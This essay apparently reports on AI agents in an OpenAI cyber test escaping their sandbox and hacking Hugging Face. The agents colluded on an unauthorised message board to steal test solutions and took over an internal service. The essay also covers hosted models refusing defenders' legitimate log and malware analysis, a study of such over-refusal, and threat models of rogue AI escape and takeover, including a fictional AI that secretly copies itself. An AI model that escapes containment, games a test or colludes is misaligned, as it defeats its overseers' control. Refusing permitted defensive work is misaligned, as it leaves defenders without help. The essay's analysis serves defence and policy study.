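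A rogue AI would need popular support less than al-Zarqawi did. It wouldn't have to live among villagers who could report it, so it might lack al-Zawahiri's practical reason for avoiding massacres. But it would need electricity, network connections and replacement chips. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that caused a great disaster could cut off its own supplies.

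## AI safeguards that refused the defenders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered hackers in its systems in July 2026. Its investigators asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because of their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model turn down certain requests. The hackers were AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, and they did not have this problem because their developer, OpenAI, had reduced their safeguards for a test.

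### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It wanted to see the most the models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests (OpenAI, 2026). It relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet.

On 8 July agents escaped that environment. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test and broke into its systems to get them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

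Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an AI system that sorts its security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The company did not yet know who was responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July.

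OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the hackers. OpenAI announced the discovery on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June its staff traced a security alert to agents using an internal service to exchange messages, but decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the service. The staff took the service offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. No law or safeguard prevented OpenAI from halting the tests for longer, so this was an organisational failure.

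Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, so their count leaves out agents that had exchanged messages in May and June.

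### What the refusals cost

Hugging Face's investigators first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' servers. To reconstruct the attack, they had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests. The company used Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

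The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no outside company's filters apply. GLM-5.2 helped the investigators decipher most of the agents' encrypted code. Hugging Face said its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. However, the company detected the intrusion that same week and had analysed more than 17,000 events by Thursday 16 July, so the refusals delayed the analysis by a few days at most, and probably by hours. They affected only the analysis, because an AI system had already flagged the intrusion. Slow analysis can still do harm if stolen passwords remain in use in the meantime.

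Cleaning up after the agents probably took more work than changing models, and that work had nothing to do with the safeguards. Rob Lee, a former head of research at the security training organisation SANS, wrote that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered test code that investigators could not tell apart from real malware.

When a model refuses to help, the defender loses time switching to the next best model, plus whatever that model does less well. Both losses were unusually small for Hugging Face, which specialises in open-weight models and had the staff and machines to run one. A hospital with two IT workers would have needed much longer to switch. Hugging Face was also lucky with the timing, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only about a month earlier.

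A Hugging Face employee said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it as a simulation. A less careful attacker, such as a ransomware gang, could have been locking files while the investigators looked for another model.

Because the analysis ran in-house, the working credentials in the attack records stayed inside the company. Using the hosted models would have meant sending them out.

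### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

Before it knew who had attacked it, Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". This was largely true, but only because OpenAI had chosen to test its models that way. OpenAI later found that its normal filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In its preliminary experiments, the standard instructions in its coding tool Codex cut attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of the usual rate. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

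OpenAI reported these results itself, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But if the results are even roughly right, safeguards similar to those that delayed the defenders could have prevented the attack. The lack of safeguards also did much more damage than the delay, which anyone citing Hugging Face as a reason to scrap them has to explain.

A company still has to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do, but it can keep monitoring the model during the test. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents' written reasoning during such tests, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

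### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students wrote during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The students defend working computer systems against professional hackers, so the researchers treated every prompt as a legitimate request. They counted refusals by three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

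| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a security term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests and Llama 6.6%. Most surprisingly, students who claimed authorisation by saying they were on the defending team were refused more often than students who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

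The overall rate implies that only about 120 prompts contained one of the listed security terms, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved prompts with none of them. Campbell and colleagues also report that models refused half of the prompts that combined a security term with a claim of authorisation, but by the same arithmetic there were about ten such prompts.

Single words explain little about the refusals. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning, and another to predict them from security terms and claims of authorisation alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.83 and the second 0.57. The models seem to have reacted to each request's overall resemblance to hacking, which is harder to fix than an overcautious list of words.

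#### Reasons for caution

The study probably overstates how often the models refused. It identified refusals by searching for phrases, including "could be used for", which can also appear in a helpful answer that ends with a warning. When three people checked a sample of 200 answers, they counted 35% as refusals, while the phrase search counted 50%. If the search overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the overall refusal rate would be about 8.5%.

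Some requests were also less clearly defensive than the competition's purpose suggests. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. A person who didn't know about the competition might also have hesitated to help.

The comparisons also show only associations, since the researchers did not randomly assign security terms or claims of authorisation. Students who mentioned their authority may have been asking for riskier things. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote prompts to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the claims themselves increased refusals. But a model that refuses a request once may answer the same words on a second try, so chance could explain part of the fall.

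The students could also rephrase a refused request or look up the answer. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its score, but the paper reports no result. The 12.2% refusal rate therefore does not measure how much effectiveness a defender loses. An automated defender might lose more than a student, because it may carry on after a refusal without telling anyone it skipped a step.

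The results also don't fit Hugging Face's experience well. None of the students' prompts about log analysis was refused, but the hosted models blocked Hugging Face's log analysis. The students may have been asking how to search a log, whereas Hugging Face submitted thousands of real attack commands. This single incident shows that the models of 2026 still refuse some legitimate work, but not how often they do.

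### Verified access for defenders

Anyone can type that they are authorised, so the claim is very weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic now verify users' identities and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

When OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and some researchers could join a further tier by invitation, according to a summary on daily.dev. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They could also use a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Hugging Face joined only after the intrusion. In a newer form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for extra identification and details of their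 work, and warns that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave these terms in early December 2026:

| Access | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but running late |
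| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | None |

Defense access covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do. But approved users may still have some requests refused while Anthropic adjusts its safeguards, and the company does not say how many.

In October Anthropic listed reasons for leaving an organisation out: Anthropic can't confirm who the organisation is, the organisation's main business isn't defence, or a government might be able to force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

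Security firms need separate approval before they use the models for clients. This matters most to small companies, because companies without their own experts usually hire such a firm when hackers break in. If the firm does not already have approval, its client has to wait too.

Privacy is another obstacle. In April Anthropic did not accept organisations that had arranged for it to keep none of their data. Anthropic says that by July they could apply if they set up a separate workspace where it did keep data. It still requires data retention by default, with exceptions for some organisations, to watch for misuse. So a company that cannot let stolen credentials leave its own machines may need an open-weight model even if Anthropic approves its application.

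#### Attacks that take hours

At the time of the intrusion, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Saturday 11 July, when the agents first got into its production systems, it might have waited until Tuesday, the day after the agents' last recorded action.

Other attackers are faster. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI tool for automating break-ins that attackers had been using against organisations around the world since at least August. On 1 December CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency bulletin about attackers' use of ARTEX and similar tools, including PentAGI and HexStrike. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in some cases attackers using ARTEX went from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Those cases may have been much faster than average, but a two-day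 decision would come too late even for an attack that took several times as long.

Anthropic's page describes no faster route for a company under attack. Creating one would be risky, because a hacker could claim to be facing an emergency and staff would have little time to check. Defenders can avoid the problem by applying before they need access. The FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, a 90-day campaign it began on 30 November. MeriTalk reports that the bureau wants organisations to prepare for automated intrusions by deciding who can act in an emergency.

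Lee recommends that companies also test an open-weight model in advance, because a request for an exception may fail when they need one. An industry report on the incident, which he helped write, makes the same recommendation, and Hugging Face's experience supports it.

### The case for keeping the safeguards

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, drew a different conclusion, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that during an attack, defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code. Although its business depends on open models, the company said in its disclosure that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

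Safeguards on hosted models can reduce the effectiveness of both the defender (h in the earlier model) and the attacker (k). They help the defence if k falls by a larger proportion than h. Suppose a defender with ten times the attacker's resources holds 91% of the time without safeguards. If safeguards make the defender 5% less effective and the attacker 20% less effective, the defence holds 92% of the time. If the attacker can use an equally good model without safeguards, only the defender becomes less effective, and the figure falls to 90%.

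Sacks's argument therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. Forlini noted a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If attackers can download a model that does everything the hosted ones do, a hosted model's refusal does little to stop them. But defenders can use the downloadable model too, as they did at Hugging Face, so a refusal also hinders them less.

The argument for safeguards is strongest for models much more capable than any that people can download. OpenAI's agents, running with reduced refusals, found and used previously unknown flaws. Selling the same ability to every customer would give it to people who could never have found such flaws themselves. Anthropic warned in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) that AI was rapidly reducing the time and skill needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

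Attackers do use hosted models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-backed group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. The safeguards had not kept the group out, but Anthropic could see what it was doing, which no provider can do when a model runs on the attacker's own machines.

The present safeguards may still be in the wrong place. Anthropic had a recent reason to be strict when Hugging Face asked its models for help. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. A developer risks more if its model helps a hacker, which can lose it access to whole markets, than if the model refuses a defender, which may only annoy a customer. FBI staff had a similar reason to share too little in 2001. Verified access reduces the imbalance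 by making it safer for developers to help defenders, but it helps only those who apply in time.

Everyone else still falls back on open-weight models, and most of the pressure to restrict them in the United States concerns Chinese ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues against a general ban. He accepts that Chinese models can contain hidden flaws, but points out that a ban would have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face during an attack. The company could have looked for another open-weight model, but unless it had already tested one, it would have had to delay the investigation to test it.

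## Would obeying the law handicap an aligned AI?

When AI models refused to help Hugging Face, its investigators switched to another model. A law is harder to get around because it applies to defenders whichever model they use. This worries people who expect AI systems will one day have to protect the world from other AI systems. They fear that an aligned AI, which does what its legitimate principals intend and stays within the limits they set, would lose to a rogue AI that ignores every limit.

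### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most things people can.) One reason is that attacking is often easier than defending. The people in charge may also not trust their own AGI enough to let it act, and responsible owners are reluctant to use an AGI aggressively.

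Suppose a company's AI works out that the surest way to stop an escaped system is to break into 50,000 computers the system might use next. The company's directors would probably refuse, because they would be committing thousands of crimes on the advice of a machine they can't fully check, to prevent something that hasn't happened yet.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The options he thought might work were drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct. He thought governments and companies were unlikely to adopt them. The law is only part of this argument, since the attacker's advantage and the owners' distrust would remain even if legislators repealed every relevant law.

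The law is more central to Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They point out that a defensive AI would belong to people or companies who are liable for what it does, so in practice it could not operate outside the law. A rogue AI could spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money. They describe five legal roles that a defensive AI could fill:

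| Role | Where it could act | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Its clients' own systems | Few legal options on anyone else's servers |
| Police | The state's own territory | Can act only once an AI breaks the law |
| Army | Abroad | The laws of war; usually can't act against its own citizens; may start a war |
| Security service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could lead to escalation |
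| Sovereign | Wherever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

A "sovereign" here is an AI that has taken over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader.

Some of these limits are looser than the table suggests. Attempting a crime or conspiring to commit one is usually also a crime, so the police can act before any damage is done. Since August 2026, an American government programme has allowed approved companies to act on other people's servers. But if an AI gained power only by lawful persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

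Otto and SammyDMartin also considered letting a defensive AI break the law. They thought the public backlash could be so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to break the law even slightly. This seems exaggerated, since the backlash was slow and limited when the CIA tortured captives and when Spanish officials hired killers. People might react faster to a powerful AI, though, because they would have more reason to fear it.

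### The single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin call their main argument the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough to take over, then the defender's success in other domains won't prevent a takeover. Stated this way, the theorem is true by definition. The open questions are whether winning in any single domain is enough to take over, and how likely the defender is to hold every such domain.

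The contest formula from the start, hR/(hR + 1), gives a rough answer to the second. Suppose there are five such domains, the defender has ten times the attacker's resources in each, and the results are independent. As before, the defender holds each one 91% of the time if rules cost it nothing (h = 1) and 75% if they take away 70% of its effectiveness (h = 0.3). The chances of holding all five are

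(10/11)⁵ = 62% and (3/4)⁵ = 24%.

A handicap that raises a defender's chance of losing a single contest by 16 percentage points therefore raises its chance of losing over five by 38 points. But even a defender with no rules loses 38% of the time over five contests, half the restrained defender's 76%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five contests are independent. If one factor decided them all, such as which side had the cleverer AI, the defender would hold all five as often as it holds one, which is 91% or 75% of the time. The true figure is probably between the results for these two cases, since the same AI might be fighting in every domain. The defender's chances could also be worse than independence implies if it can protect one domain only by neglecting another.

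Rules also weaken defences more in some domains than in others. If they reduce h to 0.3 in hacking but have no effect in the other four domains, all five defences hold 51% of the time. Otto and SammyDMartin's estimates, which they call speculative, give attackers the greatest advantage in biology. The main difficulty there is technical, because an attacker may be able to make a pathogen faster than anyone can detect it. Transmissible vaccines, one of the defences they list, do raise a legal problem, because they would spread to people who had never agreed to take them.

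A defender can improve its odds by having several layers of defence in each domain, as Otto and SammyDMartin recommend. If each domain has three layers, and each layer stops an attack 75% of the time, an attack gets through all three only 1.6% of the time. All five domains then hold 92% of the time with the rules still in force. But here the assumption that layers fail independently favours the defender, because one trick might get past all three layers if they use the same AI model.

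In their worked example of layered defences, an imaginary logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself onto other systems and exploits weaknesses in warehouse controls. One set of monitors detects unusual network traffic, and another detects how much computing power it is using. The operators disconnect its servers and fix the flaws before it can do much harm.

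The people who run LogiCore-7 want to stop it, so nobody in this story has to break the law. The law is an obstacle when an owner refuses to stop his AI, either because he wants it to take over or because he doesn't believe it is dangerous. The same is true when a rogue AI is running on hijacked computers whose owners can't be reached in time.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

The best-known argument on the other side is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. If that is true, people who start with aligned AIs and 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence, because they can carry out a plan similar to the unaligned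 AI's on a much larger scale.

The name comes from game theory. In some games where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it instead. This proof fails if one player has moves the other lacks. Critics therefore count laws, customs and taboos among the reasons to doubt Christiano's assumption. They add that an unaligned AI could start a war or a pandemic that hurts people far more than it hurts AIs.

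How much a forbidden move matters depends on whether there is a lawful substitute:

| What a rogue AI might do | Lawful substitute | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack servers | Rent or buy them | Money |
| Steal money | Earn or borrow it | Time |
| Read private messages | Get a warrant or the owner's consent | Time, and cases where the judge or owner refuses |
| Break into an enemy's servers | Ask the hosting company or a court to cut them off | Time, and servers in countries that won't help |
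| Threaten to release a pandemic | None | A threat it would not want to carry out |

A defender with most of the world's money and computers can easily afford the first two substitutes. The next two are more of a problem because they take time and sometimes fail. The last disadvantage comes from caring about people, not from the law. An aligned AI would not release a pandemic even if it were legal, because that would kill the people it is meant to protect.

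Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, saw a conflict between competing well and being corrigible, which here means respecting what the user wants at the time. An AI that respects its user's wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes, and the user may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad wishes, such as gaining influence the user can use later while keeping the user in control. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was describing the user's wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe, and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

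Anyone who writes legal powers for a defensive AI faces a similar choice. A judge can easily check an order to delete one program from 4,000 listed computers, but the AI needs another order when the program spreads to other computers. An order to "stop the rogue AI" would avoid that delay, but the judge would be approving actions they had never seen.

Christiano's assumption and the single domain theorem also describe different kinds of contest. Christiano was concerned with shares of influence, where an AI with 1% of the resources gets about 1% of the future. In the theorem, the same AI could get everything by finding one decisive weapon. Both can be right, and which applies depends mainly on whether such a weapon exists and whether the defender can block it.

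### What lawful standing is worth

A lawful defender can use resources that a rogue AI would have to steal or do without. Otto and SammyDMartin list money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. Police can seize a server and arrest the people who maintain it. Companies can share data about an attack, and developers can openly warn one another and agree on a response, while a rogue AI that contacts possible allies risks exposing itself.

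A lawful defender can also make promises that courts will enforce. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, describe contracts as the law's basic tool for making cooperation credible. A company that rents its computers to a lawful defender can sue if it isn't paid, whereas a rogue AI's partners would have no legal recourse, like the hacker whom the BlackCat gang cheated.

The developer's largest advantage may be computing power. A rogue AI earning $200 million a year could rent about 11,000 specialised chips at the price assumed earlier. A developer with 220,000 chips would have 20 times as many, and would hold 86% of the time even at h = 0.3. But most of its chips would be busy with customers and research. If it used only 5% of them for defence, the two sides would have equal computing power, and under the same rules the developer would hold only 23% of the time. The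 great powers that Mack studied lost small wars partly because they used little of their strength. A developer could make the same mistake, so it should decide in advance how quickly it could move its chips from ordinary work to defence.

A defender that breaks the law may lose some of these advantages. It would keep the chips it owns, at least for a while, but customers might leave, foreign police might stop helping, and other companies might refuse to share data with it.

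### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

So far "obeying the law" has meant that an AI's owner obeys it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making the AI itself obey it. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but won't break the law for him, even if ordered to. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits its principal. A henchman may still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search.

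O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments using AI, so their proposal is not mainly about fighting rogue AIs. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that safeguard. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that before giving AI agents government power, officials should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. A powerful defensive AI would need this check as much as any other AI, because a leader could also use such a system against his opponents.

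#### Which laws, and how strictly

The agents would not have to obey every law perfectly. *Law-Following AI* prioritizes the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. It leaves the exact list open. Older proposals would have had programmers translate a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read the laws themselves, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

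They focus on American law. An agent defending against a rogue AI would often have to act in several countries at once, and their laws may conflict. If the agent obeys the strictest law that applies, a rogue AI can hide in whichever country restricts defenders the most. If it obeys only American law, other governments may treat it as an attacker.

When the law is unclear, the agent may sometimes act even though it thinks the action might be illegal. This matters a great deal for defence, because an agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would behave like the FBI staff who, in 2001, shared less information with criminal investigators than the rules known as "the wall" allowed.

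The right limit is not obvious, though. Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to contain a rogue AI, and each has an independent 2% chance of being illegal. If it accepts up to 5% risk on each step, it will take all of them, with a 55% chance of breaking the law at least once. If it accepts only 5% for the whole job, it will stop after two steps. A sensible limit would also depend on how serious the violation is and whether anyone can undo it.

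#### The competitive disadvantage

An obvious objection is that people will prefer henchmen, since a henchman can do everything a law-following agent can and more. *Law-Following AI* concedes that henchmen may have a market, especially among criminals, and proposes making them harder to build and use. Courts could fine people who deploy them, and regulators could require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in a high-stakes job. Technical controls could also keep henchmen off large-scale computing systems.

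In the model, these measures raise R by taking resources from the attacker without changing the defender's h. They should work well against companies that want to stay in business. They would be less effective against a foreign government and have little effect on a rogue AI running on hijacked machines, although losing access to large data centres would still limit the AI's growth.

Threats of punishment are unlikely to control a rogue AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI which already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose by harming them. That strengthens the case for building in obedience to the law from the start, but nobody is sure this can be done reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether it is technically feasible. An agent might obey the law in every test and then break it once it judges that nobody is watching.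 The defender would then have accepted the restrictions without gaining a trustworthy agent.

Supporters of law-following AI are also cautious. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following agents a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

### Published rules for AI models

Developers already write rules of this kind for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute limits. Claude must never help anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, or help a group seize illegitimate and extreme power. These limits restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others. Claude therefore may not attack one power grid even to stop a rogue AI from attacking several.

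The constitution also puts human oversight ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement for now. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse it, but it may not deceive the people responsible for it or resist being shut down. Anthropic admits that this could lead to a worse outcome when Claude would have been right to act alone. It accepts that risk because nobody can yet verify whether an AI's judgement is good enough to trust.

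OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the companies and people who use its models. The highest rules forbid models from acting illegally or helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Models also may not adopt goals of their own, including enforcing the law when nobody has asked them to. If an agent following the Model Spec discovered a rogue AI while doing someone's accounts, it could tell the user but could not start hunting the rogue AI.

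Waiting for human approval could handicap an aligned AI more than the absolute limits do, because it affects many more decisions. If a rogue AI doubles the number of machines it controls every 20 minutes, an hour's wait lets it grow from 10 machines to 80. A person approving each step would be far too slow, but could instead approve a plan for the first hour and limit which machines the aligned AI may touch.

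#### What an adversary can learn

Publishing these rules lets users and governments compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised, but it also lets adversaries learn where the model will stop. If every defensive AI refuses to damage a power company's systems, those systems become a good place for a rogue AI to hide, just as a hospital would be for a gunman if no one could ever attack it. The rogue AI wouldn't be completely safe there, because a defensive AI could still help the power company remove it from the company's computers.

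A known rule is easier to exploit when identical copies of a model follow it. If copies of one model guard 1,000 hospitals, an attacker can test false stories on his own account until one persuades the model to stand aside, then use that story on all 1,000 at once. Terrorists studying the CAPPS profile, by contrast, had to take flights and risk being noticed. Human guards differ from one another, so a lie that fools one may not fool the next.

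Keeping the rules secret would not help for long, because anyone with an account can learn them by asking many questions. Using several different models would help more. Developers can also vary when a monitor checks an agent's work or which requests need a second opinion.

### Options against a rogue AI that has spread

If all these defences failed, a government might face a rogue AI running on computers around the world. RAND, an American research institute, studied three possible responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found none promising. Asking whether each would work without any legal limits is one way to judge how much the law contributes to their poor prospects.

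The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A 1963 treaty bans such explosions, but the other obstacles are bigger. One explosion affects only part of the planet, and shielded computers might survive. The pulse could also knock out the electricity that hospitals and water systems need, so a government that cared about its people would hesitate even without the treaty.

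Shutting down the internet would cause less permanent damage, but no single organization could do it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, designed to route traffic around failures. Governments would need the cooperation of companies in almost every country, and copies of the AI could keep running on machines that were already infected. Payments, deliveries and emergency calls would fail while the internet was down. Emergency laws could help a government shut down the networks in its own country, but would give it no power over networks elsewhere.

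The third option is to release another AI to find the rogue one and either destroy it or take over the computers it needs. The law is a real obstacle here, because the second AI would have to enter millions of machines without their owners' permission. But even if the law were changed, that AI would still have to find and beat a hidden enemy, and its makers might lose control of it.

All three options become relevant only after a rogue AI has spread widely. Legal limits probably matter more earlier, when the AI is on a few hundred machines and a quick, precise intervention could still remove it.

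### Reducing the handicap

Legislators could give defensive AIs wider powers in advance. Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could threaten citizens and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger. Israel's experience with interrogation shows that an exception can spread far once officials no longer fear punishment. But entering a computer is easier to control than torture because it leaves a record. A law could allow entry only to remove a named AI system, require officials to notify every owner and pay for any damage, and expire after a few weeks.

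A government has more legal freedom than a company, and Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that it could assign an aligned AI to its police, army or security services. That would solve many of the problems a private defender faces at home, but would not give the AI access to servers in countries that refuse to help. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in a few people's hands, which is what O'Keefe and colleagues fear most.

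Faster approval keeps the outside check and gives up less control. In the FBI's past clean-ups, the courts were rarely the only cause of delay, because the investigators' own work was slow. If AI reduces that work from months to an hour, a judge who takes two days will become the main cause of delay. Governments could prepare by keeping judges on call and asking them to review standard plans before an emergency. The judges would still need time to understand an unfamiliar case, and an AI that writes its own warrant applications could mislead them.

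Other defences need no legal exception. Companies can fix software flaws, check the identity of people who rent large amounts of computing power, and screen orders for dangerous DNA. Consent can also make an otherwise illegal action lawful. If cloud customers agree in advance that the provider may disconnect and inspect their machines when a rogue AI is running on them, the provider doesn't have to find each owner during an attack. Such agreements would cover many of the powerful machines that a large AI needs, though not hijacked home computers.

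Salib and Goldstein propose changing the attacker's incentives instead, by giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs. An AI with property and profitable contracts would have something to lose, so fines could deter it, and peaceful trade might be worth more to it than an attack. They acknowledge that such rights could help a misaligned AI gain power. The incentive would fail if people had nothing useful left to trade.

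Finally, some people might be willing to release a friendly AI that nobody could restrain or correct, one of the drastic options Byrnes considered. If this raised the defenders' chance of holding one domain from 75% to 91%, it would be a bad bet whenever the AI had more than a 17.5% chance of turning out to be dangerous itself. With five independent domains, the chance of holding all of them would rise from 24% to 62%, so the bet would look worthwhile even if the AI had a 50% chance of being dangerous. People who accept the single domain theorem may therefore find the bet tempting. Before releasing the AI, they would need good evidence that the domains really are independent and that no lawful layer of defence could raise the 24%.
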